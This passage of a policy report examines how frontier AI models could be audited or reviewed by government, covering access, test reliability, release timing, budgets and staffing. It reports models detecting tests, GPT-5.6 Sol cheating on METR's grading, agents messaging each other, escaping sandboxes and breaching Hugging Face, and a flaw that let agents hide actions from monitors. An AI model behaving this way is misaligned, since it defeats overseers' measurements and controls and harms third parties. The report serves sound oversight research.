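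The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details, and an employee can do valuable safety work and still break a reasonable rule. But the dismissals could make other employees less candid even if OpenAI had good grounds. In a post on X reported by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. An examiner will learn less from interviewing frightened employees, regardless of the contract's terms.

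The three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may deal with them. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### How to give examiners more access

Giving private auditors security clearances would answer Gottheimer's objection most directly. A government agency has to sponsor the audit firm, and normally only US citizens qualify, which would exclude many AI researchers. The auditor would also need a secure place to run the model, and the developer might have to copy the model's weights there.

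Clearances also give the government power over auditors. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by staff at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. The company employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had contradicted Trump about the 2020 election. Courts rarely overrule such decisions. An auditor whose business depended on clearances might hesitate to call a model dangerous if the White House wanted it released.

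With a joint team, fewer people would need clearances. The auditor would get the best answers it could out of the model, and cleared officials would judge whether those answers gave real help with a weapon. A similar arrangement worked in 2025, when the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff could use without clearances, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for nuclear conversations. But the auditor would have to accept the officials' judgement without seeing the reasons, so an audit report should identify the conclusions that depend on that judgement.

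Neither remedy gives the examiner more access to the company's confidential information. As Brundage and colleagues point out, developers usually grant deep access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A legal right of access would change that, but its value depends on what it covers. MeriTalk's description of the NSA's access under the American AI Security Act doesn't mention staff interviews or records of internal incidents, so the NSA might see less of the company than METR did. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act's auditors could demand unredacted records and speak to staff.

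Developers will object that every extra reader could leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason to be cautious about this.

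After a serious incident, examiners should also have the right to choose their own questions. The LessWrong commenter who criticised METR's terms wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The board can subpoena evidence, and the aircraft's maker provides technical help but takes no part in the board's analysis. An equivalent for AI would have to require developers to preserve the model involved and let investigators run it in a secure setting.

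Employees need protection when they answer an examiner's questions. It is already illegal for nuclear plant operators to punish workers for giving information to the federal regulator. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report dangers, but mainly when they go to the authorities or to people inside the company, so it may not cover a conversation with METR. Congress could extend protection to employees who talk to accredited auditors, and require developers to give written reasons when they dismiss someone who has recently helped one. The protection shouldn't cover leaks of unrelated trade secrets. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, a judge or labour official could review the confidential evidence in private and decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

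### Who checks a secret review

Government reviewers may see more than private auditors, but if their findings stay secret, the public has to trust the reviewers. A reviewer could miss a danger, or clear a model for political reasons, and nobody outside would know. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Emma Hatheway (2026) objects to review by intelligence agencies partly for reasons like this. She proposes a network of independent institutes that would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. She also notes that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which isn't how an independent examiner would usually describe its job.

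Her institutes would help with most risks, but they couldn't publish a finding that explains how a model helps with a weapon. The White House keeps its testing framework secret, which goes much further than that concern requires. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of an intelligence agency, and still publishes its methods, figures and doubts. It even disclosed the July accident in its own laboratory, and in October it published an account of its security changes and a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. So a government examiner can be fairly open, though the NSA is less used to openness than a civilian institute is.

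When part of a report has to stay secret, someone independent of the reviewer can read the full version and tell the public whether the omissions matter. METR did this with OpenAI's redactions. Anthropic promised to show some outside reviewers the text it had removed from its Mythos Preview risk report and ask whether the removals were appropriate. Congress could create a small panel to do the same for government reviews. Its members would have security clearances, and the reviewing agency wouldn't choose them. The panel could publish a short statement on each model, including any disagreement with the agency, without revealing the underlying weapons knowledge.

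## Whether testing before release can find the danger

Even an examiner with full access to a model needs tests that give accurate results before the harm happens. Government reviewers and private auditors use much the same tests, so inaccurate or late results are a problem for both.

### How a test can mislead

The simplest mistake in testing is to stop after too few attempts. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 2% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, and may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of getting in at least once.

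Testers also get less out of a model if they give it poor tools or little computing time. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach used an extremely large amount of reasoning, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also shared discoveries between test runs that should have been separate. A tester running one agent at a time with little computing time would have underestimated what the group could do. A report that a model failed a test therefore means little unless it also gives the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time.

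A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to label conversations as real use or tests, labelled almost 100% of the material from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, it will seem safer to the examiner than it is in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

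A model can also answer differently depending on who appears to be asking. In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the identity of the user. The models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work at AI companies, though the effects were small on average (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognised the person, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says this is no longer visible in newer models. An examiner who reads a newer model's reasoning may therefore find no sign that it has adjusted its behaviour.

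Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. An examiner probably needs to sample ordinary use to see how the model normally behaves, and also run hostile tests to look for rare dangers.

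### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's cheating can distort a test result even when the tester works hard and the model isn't trying to look harmless. This happened to METR in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete 50% of the time.

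Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes.

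Suppose a law blocked the release of any model whose time horizon exceeded a fixed limit. The table shows what would happen to Sol under three possible limits.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Limit of 10 hours | Limit of 40 hours | Limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Blocked | Released | Released |
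| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Released |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

With a limit of 40 or 100 hours, whether the public gets the model depends on the scoring rule. With a limit of 10 hours, the scoring rule no longer seems to matter, but the result is still uncertain because the interval for the lowest estimate starts at five hours. That limit would also block Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer puts at roughly the same level as Sol's lowest score.

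None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score and is more likely to pass, so a safety law that used this rule would encourage cheating. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for a long programming job when all it did was find the answer. But breaking into the grading system also takes skill, and a reviewer worried about cyberattacks should want to know about it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

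METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied partly on the developer's own figures. A law could use a score to select models for closer study, but a score alone shouldn't determine whether a developer may release a model.

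### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Judging a test properly requires comparing its forecast with what the model does after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work for OpenAI, did this for the company's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. An automated grader checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or producing banned sexual content. After the newer model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcome. For earlier models, they reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

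They also compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual method, which uses a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a kind of banned content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The usual method was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed this much, replaying conversations was right 84% of the time.

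The method was less accurate at predicting how often misbehaviour would happen. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. In that case, the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They did beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to know about.

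These results don't cover the worst dangers. The study left out business customers and OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones. To find out whether a model would help with a biological weapon, an examiner still has to ask it deliberately, in as many ways as possible.

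The study also shows that auditors who work inside a company have an advantage over outsiders. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 conversations from a public collection, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, argue that governments and independent researchers need ways to test models under realistic conditions. Private data would be better for this, but customers might not want the NSA to have their conversations, even with the names removed. An auditor could instead run the test on the company's computers and give the government only the results.

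### Danger before release

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating turned out to be more than a measurement problem. In July, agents trying to cheat on a hacking test attacked another company. OpenAI has since published a chronology:

- **May 12:** During training, an agent left a message for other agents on an internal service. OpenAI hadn't given them permission to communicate.
- **May 26:** An agent reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.
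- **July 5:** After an outage, the security team opened an investigation, and it later rebuilt the service. Its leaders didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.
- **July 8:** With the hacking tests running again, the agents found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 19:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

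The first warning came 60 days before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so nobody would have reviewed it under a law that covers only released models.

Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, 15 days after METR published its evaluation of that model. METR had noticed that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught such incidents. However, OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the hacking tests where the attack began. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

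A reviewer who tested only the customer version might also have missed behaviour that was much more common inside the company. The agents ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such tests.

OpenAI had another incident on September 20, after tightening security. An agent in training was meant to search only stored web pages, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot. One was "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. The questions were harmless, but OpenAI's response was worrying. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop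 failed, and nobody ended the run by hand for more than two hours.

*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. An examiner could have tested both assumptions before training began. OpenAI has said that it won't resume training this model, so a review before release would never have covered it.

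The problem has occurred more than once and at more than one company. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it. Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and better isolate its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

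Some people would still put the main check at release. An opinion piece in Observer compares AI companies to drug laboratories, which can experiment with dangerous compounds as long as the medicine is tested before patients take it. The analogy holds only if the laboratory contains its experiments. A dangerous compound doesn't escape by itself, but OpenAI's agents did something close to that in May, July and September. A release check is still worth having against misuse, because release gives many more people the chance to use the model for an attack.

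### Danger after release

A model that passes every test can become more dangerous later. If a developer lets a chatbot run programs, a mistake that used to produce a bad answer may delete a customer's files. OpenAI concedes that old conversations may poorly predict a model's behaviour after it gains a new tool or the product undergoes a major change.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can also change a model in ways its owner didn't intend. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, a January 2026 paper in *Nature* by Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code began to misbehave in unrelated areas, about 20% of the time for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1. A reviewer who had tested the original versions wouldn't have seen this behaviour. Both models are old, so the rates may be different for current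 ones.

Safeguards can also fail, as Fable 5's did. The hundredfold difference OpenAI measured suggests that a lot can depend on the software around a model. Publishing a model's weights combines these dangers, because anyone can then remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and connect it to any tool.

Behaviour can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions during that time, so the researchers couldn't isolate the cause. But a law that requires a new review only when the developer substantially changes the model could miss many of these shifts.

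### Choosing when to check

Lawmakers can add checks at other times. The next table covers whether each check would have helped with the two OpenAI incidents and a failure like Fable 5's.

| Check | July breach | September incident | Safeguards fail after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review at release | No | No | Only if testers find the weakness first |
| Review before training | Possibly, by finding the weak isolation | Possibly, by testing the network restrictions | No |
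| Review before internal use | Possibly, if the reviewer read the training records from May and June | No, the model was still in training | Only if testers find the weakness first |
| Continuous auditing | Possibly, from late May | Possibly, by finding that the automatic stop didn't work | Yes, if the auditor sees incident reports |
| Staged release | No | No | Yes, while few people have the model |
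| Renewed review after modification | No | No | Only if a change triggers it |

**Before training** there is no model to test, so the examiner has to check the containment and find out who can stop the run. An auditor is better placed than the government to do this because the answers depend on how the company works. The government can set minimum requirements, and the NSA's security experts could try to break the containment. Similarly, before OpenAI resumed training on October 1, it had teams of AI agents try to escape, and they found flaws it hadn't known about, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

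**Before internal use**, the examiner can test the model, and a government reviewer should handle the parts that require classified knowledge. Amodei's proposed waiting period would leave time for this. The July breach began in the kind of hacking test a reviewer would want to run, so the law should require strong containment before any testing starts. It should also count those tests as internal use. Otherwise a developer could run an unreviewed model for weeks and say it was only evaluating it.

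**Continuous auditing** suits auditors best, particularly embedded evaluators, who can follow a warning from one team to another. In late May, somebody at OpenAI knew about the agents' messages, but the people handling the July investigation didn't understand how important the messages were. An auditor who spoke to both teams might have made the connection. METR also says a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading the company's monitors, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

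No auditor can watch every agent in real time, so auditors should test the alarms. A surprise drill could have shown that OpenAI's training runs didn't stop automatically. In a pilot review published in October, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Continuous auditing can make evaluators less independent, since they may come to like the company's staff after months together. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk.

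**Staged release** lets a developer observe some failures instead of having to predict them. If the first 100,000 customers send 20 messages a day each, a failure that happens once in ten million messages will occur about every five days. Someone still has to notice it, and an auditor with access to the incident records is best placed to check that the developer is looking for such failures. The government is better suited to helping choose the early users, since it knows which infrastructure most needs protection. It could also require the developer to halt the expansion if the auditor reported a serious problem.

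Repeat review of a model works best if test results can trigger it, as well as the label given to an update. A developer could run the same tests on every update and call in the examiner whenever a result worsened by a fixed amount, even if the company considered the change minor. Auditors could check those results throughout the year. Government reviewers can't examine every small update, so they should concentrate on new weights and on tools that give a model new ways to act.

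Publishing a model's weights deserves the strictest review because no later check can undo it. The examiner should test the model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed and after fine-tuning for the dangerous task. A government reviewer is better suited to run the weapons tests. The missed-deadline clause in the American AI Security Act is especially hard to defend for this type of release. A developer can still withdraw access to a hosted model if the NSA finishes its review late, but even a one-day delay may give people time to download published weights.

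## The staff, money, computing power and time each approach needs

Whether a reviewer meets its deadline depends mainly on how many qualified people it has and how many models it must review at once. On current numbers, Gottheimer is right that private auditors lack capacity, and supporters of auditing are right that the government does too.

### What CAISI has to spend

Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, a figure he took from IFP, a think tank. IFP added the $10 million Congress gave CAISI for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, to half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan was spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

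Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, which sets aside "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. This is a ceiling, so NIST could have spent less. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

But the $15 million figure is out of date, because the loan covered only the years to September. Since then the government has run on a stopgap law that mostly keeps 2026 funding levels until December 11, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Unless some of the loan is left over, CAISI has about $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also gave the $10 million figure in November.

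The administration has asked to increase CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million, leaving fewer NIST staff for CAISI to borrow. CAISI may also have to wait for the money, because the Senate hadn't passed any 2027 spending bill by late November. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes another stopgap bill at current spending levels as apparently inevitable. The White House has suggested one that could run until March 31.

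Obernolte's H.R. 9363, which would write CAISI into law, authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in June and withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much it would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a procedural reason, which is that a House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million.

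| Annual amount | Where it comes from | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | Continues under the stopgap law |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half the loan | Ended on September 30 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | Approved by a House committee |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a "limited" CAISI | A think tank's estimate |
| $28 million | The administration's 2027 request ($27 million in IFP's account) | Congress hasn't acted on it |
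| $84 million | IFP's estimate for an "equipped" CAISI | A think tank's estimate |
| $100 million | Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, Sexton, the America First Policy Institute | Proposals only |

IFP's method shows what these sums would buy. It assumes that each technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. It adds 10% for overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% of that same total for computing. By that formula, $10 million pays for about 22 people and less than $700,000 of computing, while the $84 million budget pays for about 185 people.

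CAISI's staff would do much more than test models before release. NIST says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, including research on AI security and analysis of foreign competitors. CAISI has assessed Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. IFP's $84 million covers all of this work, and only $13.7 million of it is for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations.

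CAISI also has trouble keeping leaders. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor left after about three months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said this would bring them closer to decisions about AI, but it would also take experienced managers away from a very small organisation.

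ABC News reported on November 8 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. On November 24, however, CAISI asked for public comment on draft methods for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). These methods are useful to auditors everywhere, but the public can't learn from them how any particular model performed.

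### What the other testing bodies have

The table gives the best available figures for the main testing bodies. Several publish very little about themselves.

| Body | Staff | Money | Computing | Models examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No published count | About $10 million a year | No published figure | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| NSA | Classified | Classified | Classified | No public count |
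| UK AISI | More than three times CAISI's staff (July 2026) | About £66 million a year, or $88 million | Access to Britain's public supercomputers | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025), many of them not testers | About €9 million set aside for outside testers | No published figure | No public count |
| METR | Fewer than 50 full-time (2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026 | Free use of developers' models | No full count; includes GPT-5.6 Sol |
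| Apollo Research | No reliable total; six people assigned to OpenAI | No reliable figure | No published figure | Includes unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Irregular | No reliable figure | $80 million from investors (2025) | No published figure | Includes models from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The counts of models aren't comparable, because one body may count a week of hacking tests as an evaluation and another may count several months of work.

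The figure for UK AISI's budget is consistent with two comparisons with CAISI. ABC News says CAISI gets about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies $80 million for UK AISI if CAISI has $10 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies just under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

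The difference shows in the published results. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that it can't discuss, since some of its work is classified, but more likely it has too few technical experts. Those it has include some of the best in Washington, according to Transformer, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models.

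The NSA's capacity is the hardest to judge. It has thousands of computer security experts and was using Mythos in the spring, so it could probably set up hacking tests faster than any other agency, but biology is further from its normal work. Gottheimer's claim that the government has more capacity than private auditors depends heavily on what the NSA could do. Congress could ask the agency for a classified count of its available staff before passing his bill.

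The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than any of the others. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers that refuse. It has more than 100 staff but has still planned to buy some of its expertise, and European law lets it appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf.

In half a year, METR raised about seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation. Donors can evidently build an evaluator faster than Congress can, but money alone doesn't produce qualified people quickly, and METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

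### What a review or an audit needs

A government review and a private audit use most of the same things, but different organisations have to provide them.

| Need | Government review | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Mostly civil servants, with help from other agencies | The auditor's staff, plus a smaller team of officials who check them |
| Computing | The agency's own, or the developer's | Usually the developer's |
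| Secure facilities | Classified sites for weapons tests, and isolated networks for hacking tests | Isolated networks, and the developer's offices for confidential records |
| Standards | What a developer must submit, and what result is acceptable | What auditors must check, and how they reach an opinion |
| Legal staff | To write regulations, protect trade secrets and defend decisions in court | The same, plus licensing and disciplining auditors |
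| Supervisor | Congress, the courts and inspectors general | A public body with the skill to recognise a bad audit |

Writing the tests is the largest item in IFP's estimate, at $24.6 million including the related standards. IFP expects this cost to fall because it thinks the tests, once written, can last for many years before they need a major update. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several long tasks in METR's testing, which is a reason to doubt that. Testers also have to replace questions that leak into training data, so a realistic budget would include money for new tests every year.

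IFP's 8% for computing may be low too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used an enormous amount of computing, and an examiner testing what a large group of agents can do needs a similar amount. Developers could provide it, as they do for METR. But running a secret test on a developer's machines may reveal the test's contents to the developer, so the government needs enough computing of its own for the most sensitive tests.

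Even an agency with enough money can take a long time to hire and clear specialists. Federal agencies need about 100 days on average to hire someone, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. A specialist recruited in January might not see a classified test until the autumn. A private auditor can hire faster, but it still has to find a suitable specialist.

Both approaches also recruit from the same small pool of people. For example, according to the contributor notes in the Carnegie report on California's AI law, one of Ziosi's co-authors has joined Anthropic since finishing work on the report, and another has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. If Congress funded a large government reviewer and required private audits in the same year, the reviewer and the auditors would compete for staff with each other and with the developers.

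### Auditing needs officials too

Private auditing saves taxpayers the auditors' fees, which developers pay, but somebody still has to license the auditors, write rules for them, inspect their work and withdraw the licences of bad ones. Gujarat's auditors became honest only after someone other than the companies they audited set their pay and rechecked their readings. The colleges that did the rechecking needed their own skilled staff.

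Suppose five developers each need two audit reports a year, at $1 million per report, the low end of what Brundage and colleagues expect for a moderate-level audit. The developers would pay $10 million a year. If officials repeated one report in five, the government would pay about $2 million. If it also employed 20 people to license firms, write rules and investigate complaints, they would cost $7 million, using IFP's figure of $350,000 each. The government's total of about $9 million, which doesn't include any model testing by CAISI, is nearly all of CAISI's current budget.

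The real cost could easily be higher. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025. It oversees far more firms and audits than an AI supervisor would, but its inspectors can apply settled rules, while an AI inspector would often have to work out what a competent audit should have found.

Sexton is therefore right that both government vetting and licensed private auditors depend on a properly funded CAISI. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department, and given it the job of licensing and overseeing auditors, according to Transformer. Some House members have also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. A move would cause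 delay while staff changed buildings, managers and computer systems.

The supervisor can be smaller than a reviewer that tests every model, because it repeats only a sample of the auditors' work. It still needs people who could have done the audit themselves. An official who has never tested a frontier model can check that a report has all the required headings, but probably can't tell that the auditor gave the model too little time to succeed at its tasks.

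### Eight models in one month

The average number of reviews in progress equals the number of releases per day multiplied by the number of days each review takes. With 24 releases a year, a 30-day review gives:

24 ÷ 365 × 30 ≈ 2 reviews at once

A 60-day review gives about four. An agency with four review teams would seem to have enough staff.

But developers don't space their releases evenly. In September 2026 they released at least eight major models: Claude Fable 5.1, Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The first came out on September 1 and the last on September 30. If each had gone through a 30-day review ending the day before its release, Fable 5.1's review would have run from August 2 to August 31, and Argon's from August 31 to September 29. All eight reviews would have been open on August 31, four times the average.

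This count rests on several assumptions:

- The law covers all eight models, including the updates and the cheaper versions.
- Release to a limited group of customers counts as release.
- Each developer submits its model exactly 30 days before the date on which it actually released it.
- The reviewer has no other models to examine, such as foreign ones.

The workload estimate depends most on which releases the law is assumed to cover, and therefore on how it defines a "substantial" modification. If the law required only one review per developer in that month, the peak would fall from eight to five. If it covered only models with a new whole number in their names, just GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would count, though that would be a poor legal test because developers choose the names. Developers might also change their release timing under a review law, but they would probably still bunch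 their releases to some extent, since a company has a reason to answer a rival's launch quickly.

Suppose each review needs a team of eight specialists, two each for hacking, for biology and chemistry, for the model's behaviour, and for the engineering needed to run the tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all eight models arrive on the same day and that each team takes 30 days per model. The American AI Security Act gives the government at most 60 days, after which the developer may release the model.

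| Teams | Specialists | Their yearly cost | Reviews finished by day 30 | Reviews finished by day 60 | Models released without a finished review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | $5.6 million | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | $11.2 million | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | $22.4 million | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the agency were staffed for the average of two reviews, half of the eight September models would be released unexamined. With four teams, it would finish all eight, but only by using the full extension and delaying four releases by a month. New models arriving for review in September would then have to wait. In practice, the eight would have arrived throughout August, which would have helped a little.

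CAISI's current budget would pay for about three such teams if CAISI spent it on nothing else. The $13.7 million that IFP sets aside for monitoring and running evaluations would pay for nearly five. Congress could afford enough reviewers to handle a month like September, since $22 million is a small sum by federal standards, but finding 64 qualified people would be much harder.

An agency with eight teams would use only two on average. The others could write tests in months with few reviews, and IFP's estimate assumes a lot of that work. An agency could also save time by reviewing minor updates in two days and keeping the full 30 days for new flagship models. It would need reliable results from the developer to tell the two apart, and a developer that wanted a quick release would have a reason to describe every model as a minor update.

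Audits spread the work more evenly as long as they aren't tied to launches. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would report every six months, so eight releases in September wouldn't by themselves require eight reports. But if developers needed an auditor's certificate before each release, auditors would face the same surge of work as the government, and three small firms might have to handle it. Embedded evaluators would reduce the rush, although they could still fall behind when one company released three models in a month, as Anthropic did.

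### Charging developers

The United States dealt with a similar shortage of drug reviewers by passing a law in 1992 that let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies applying for drug approval and use the money to hire hundreds of reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target times for its decisions. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's General Accounting Office.

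Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's drug reviews. In fiscal year 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data. If developers funded all of IFP's $84 million CAISI through a fee on 24 releases a year, the fee would be $3.5 million per release. A developer that spends $100 million on computing could afford that, and would save money if the fee made the review a month faster.

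Faster decisions may have made approved drugs less safe. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If Carpenter is right, reviewers under time pressure approve some products they would otherwise have questioned. Someone with 30 days to review an AI model would face more pressure than the drug reviewers did, so fees should pay for enough staff to meet the deadline comfortably.

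A charge per model would also make the agency's income fall whenever developers released fewer models. A yearly fee on each covered developer is steadier. To fund an $84 million CAISI, five developers would each pay about $17 million, which is about 0.3% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. Like the fees for auditors, this one would have to be compulsory. Drug companies negotiate the FDA's targets every few years, when the law that sets their fees comes up for renewal. Congress could prevent the five AI companies from doing the same by setting CAISI's targets itself.

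IFP suggests raising private money less directly, through a nonprofit NIST Foundation that could accept donations from industry and philanthropists for projects such as fellowships. That could help CAISI recruit, but gifts from AI developers would create a dependence that a compulsory fee avoids.

### Finding and borrowing people

Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, told the House in July that it's hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay tops out at around $250,000, far less than industry pays even ordinary AI specialists.

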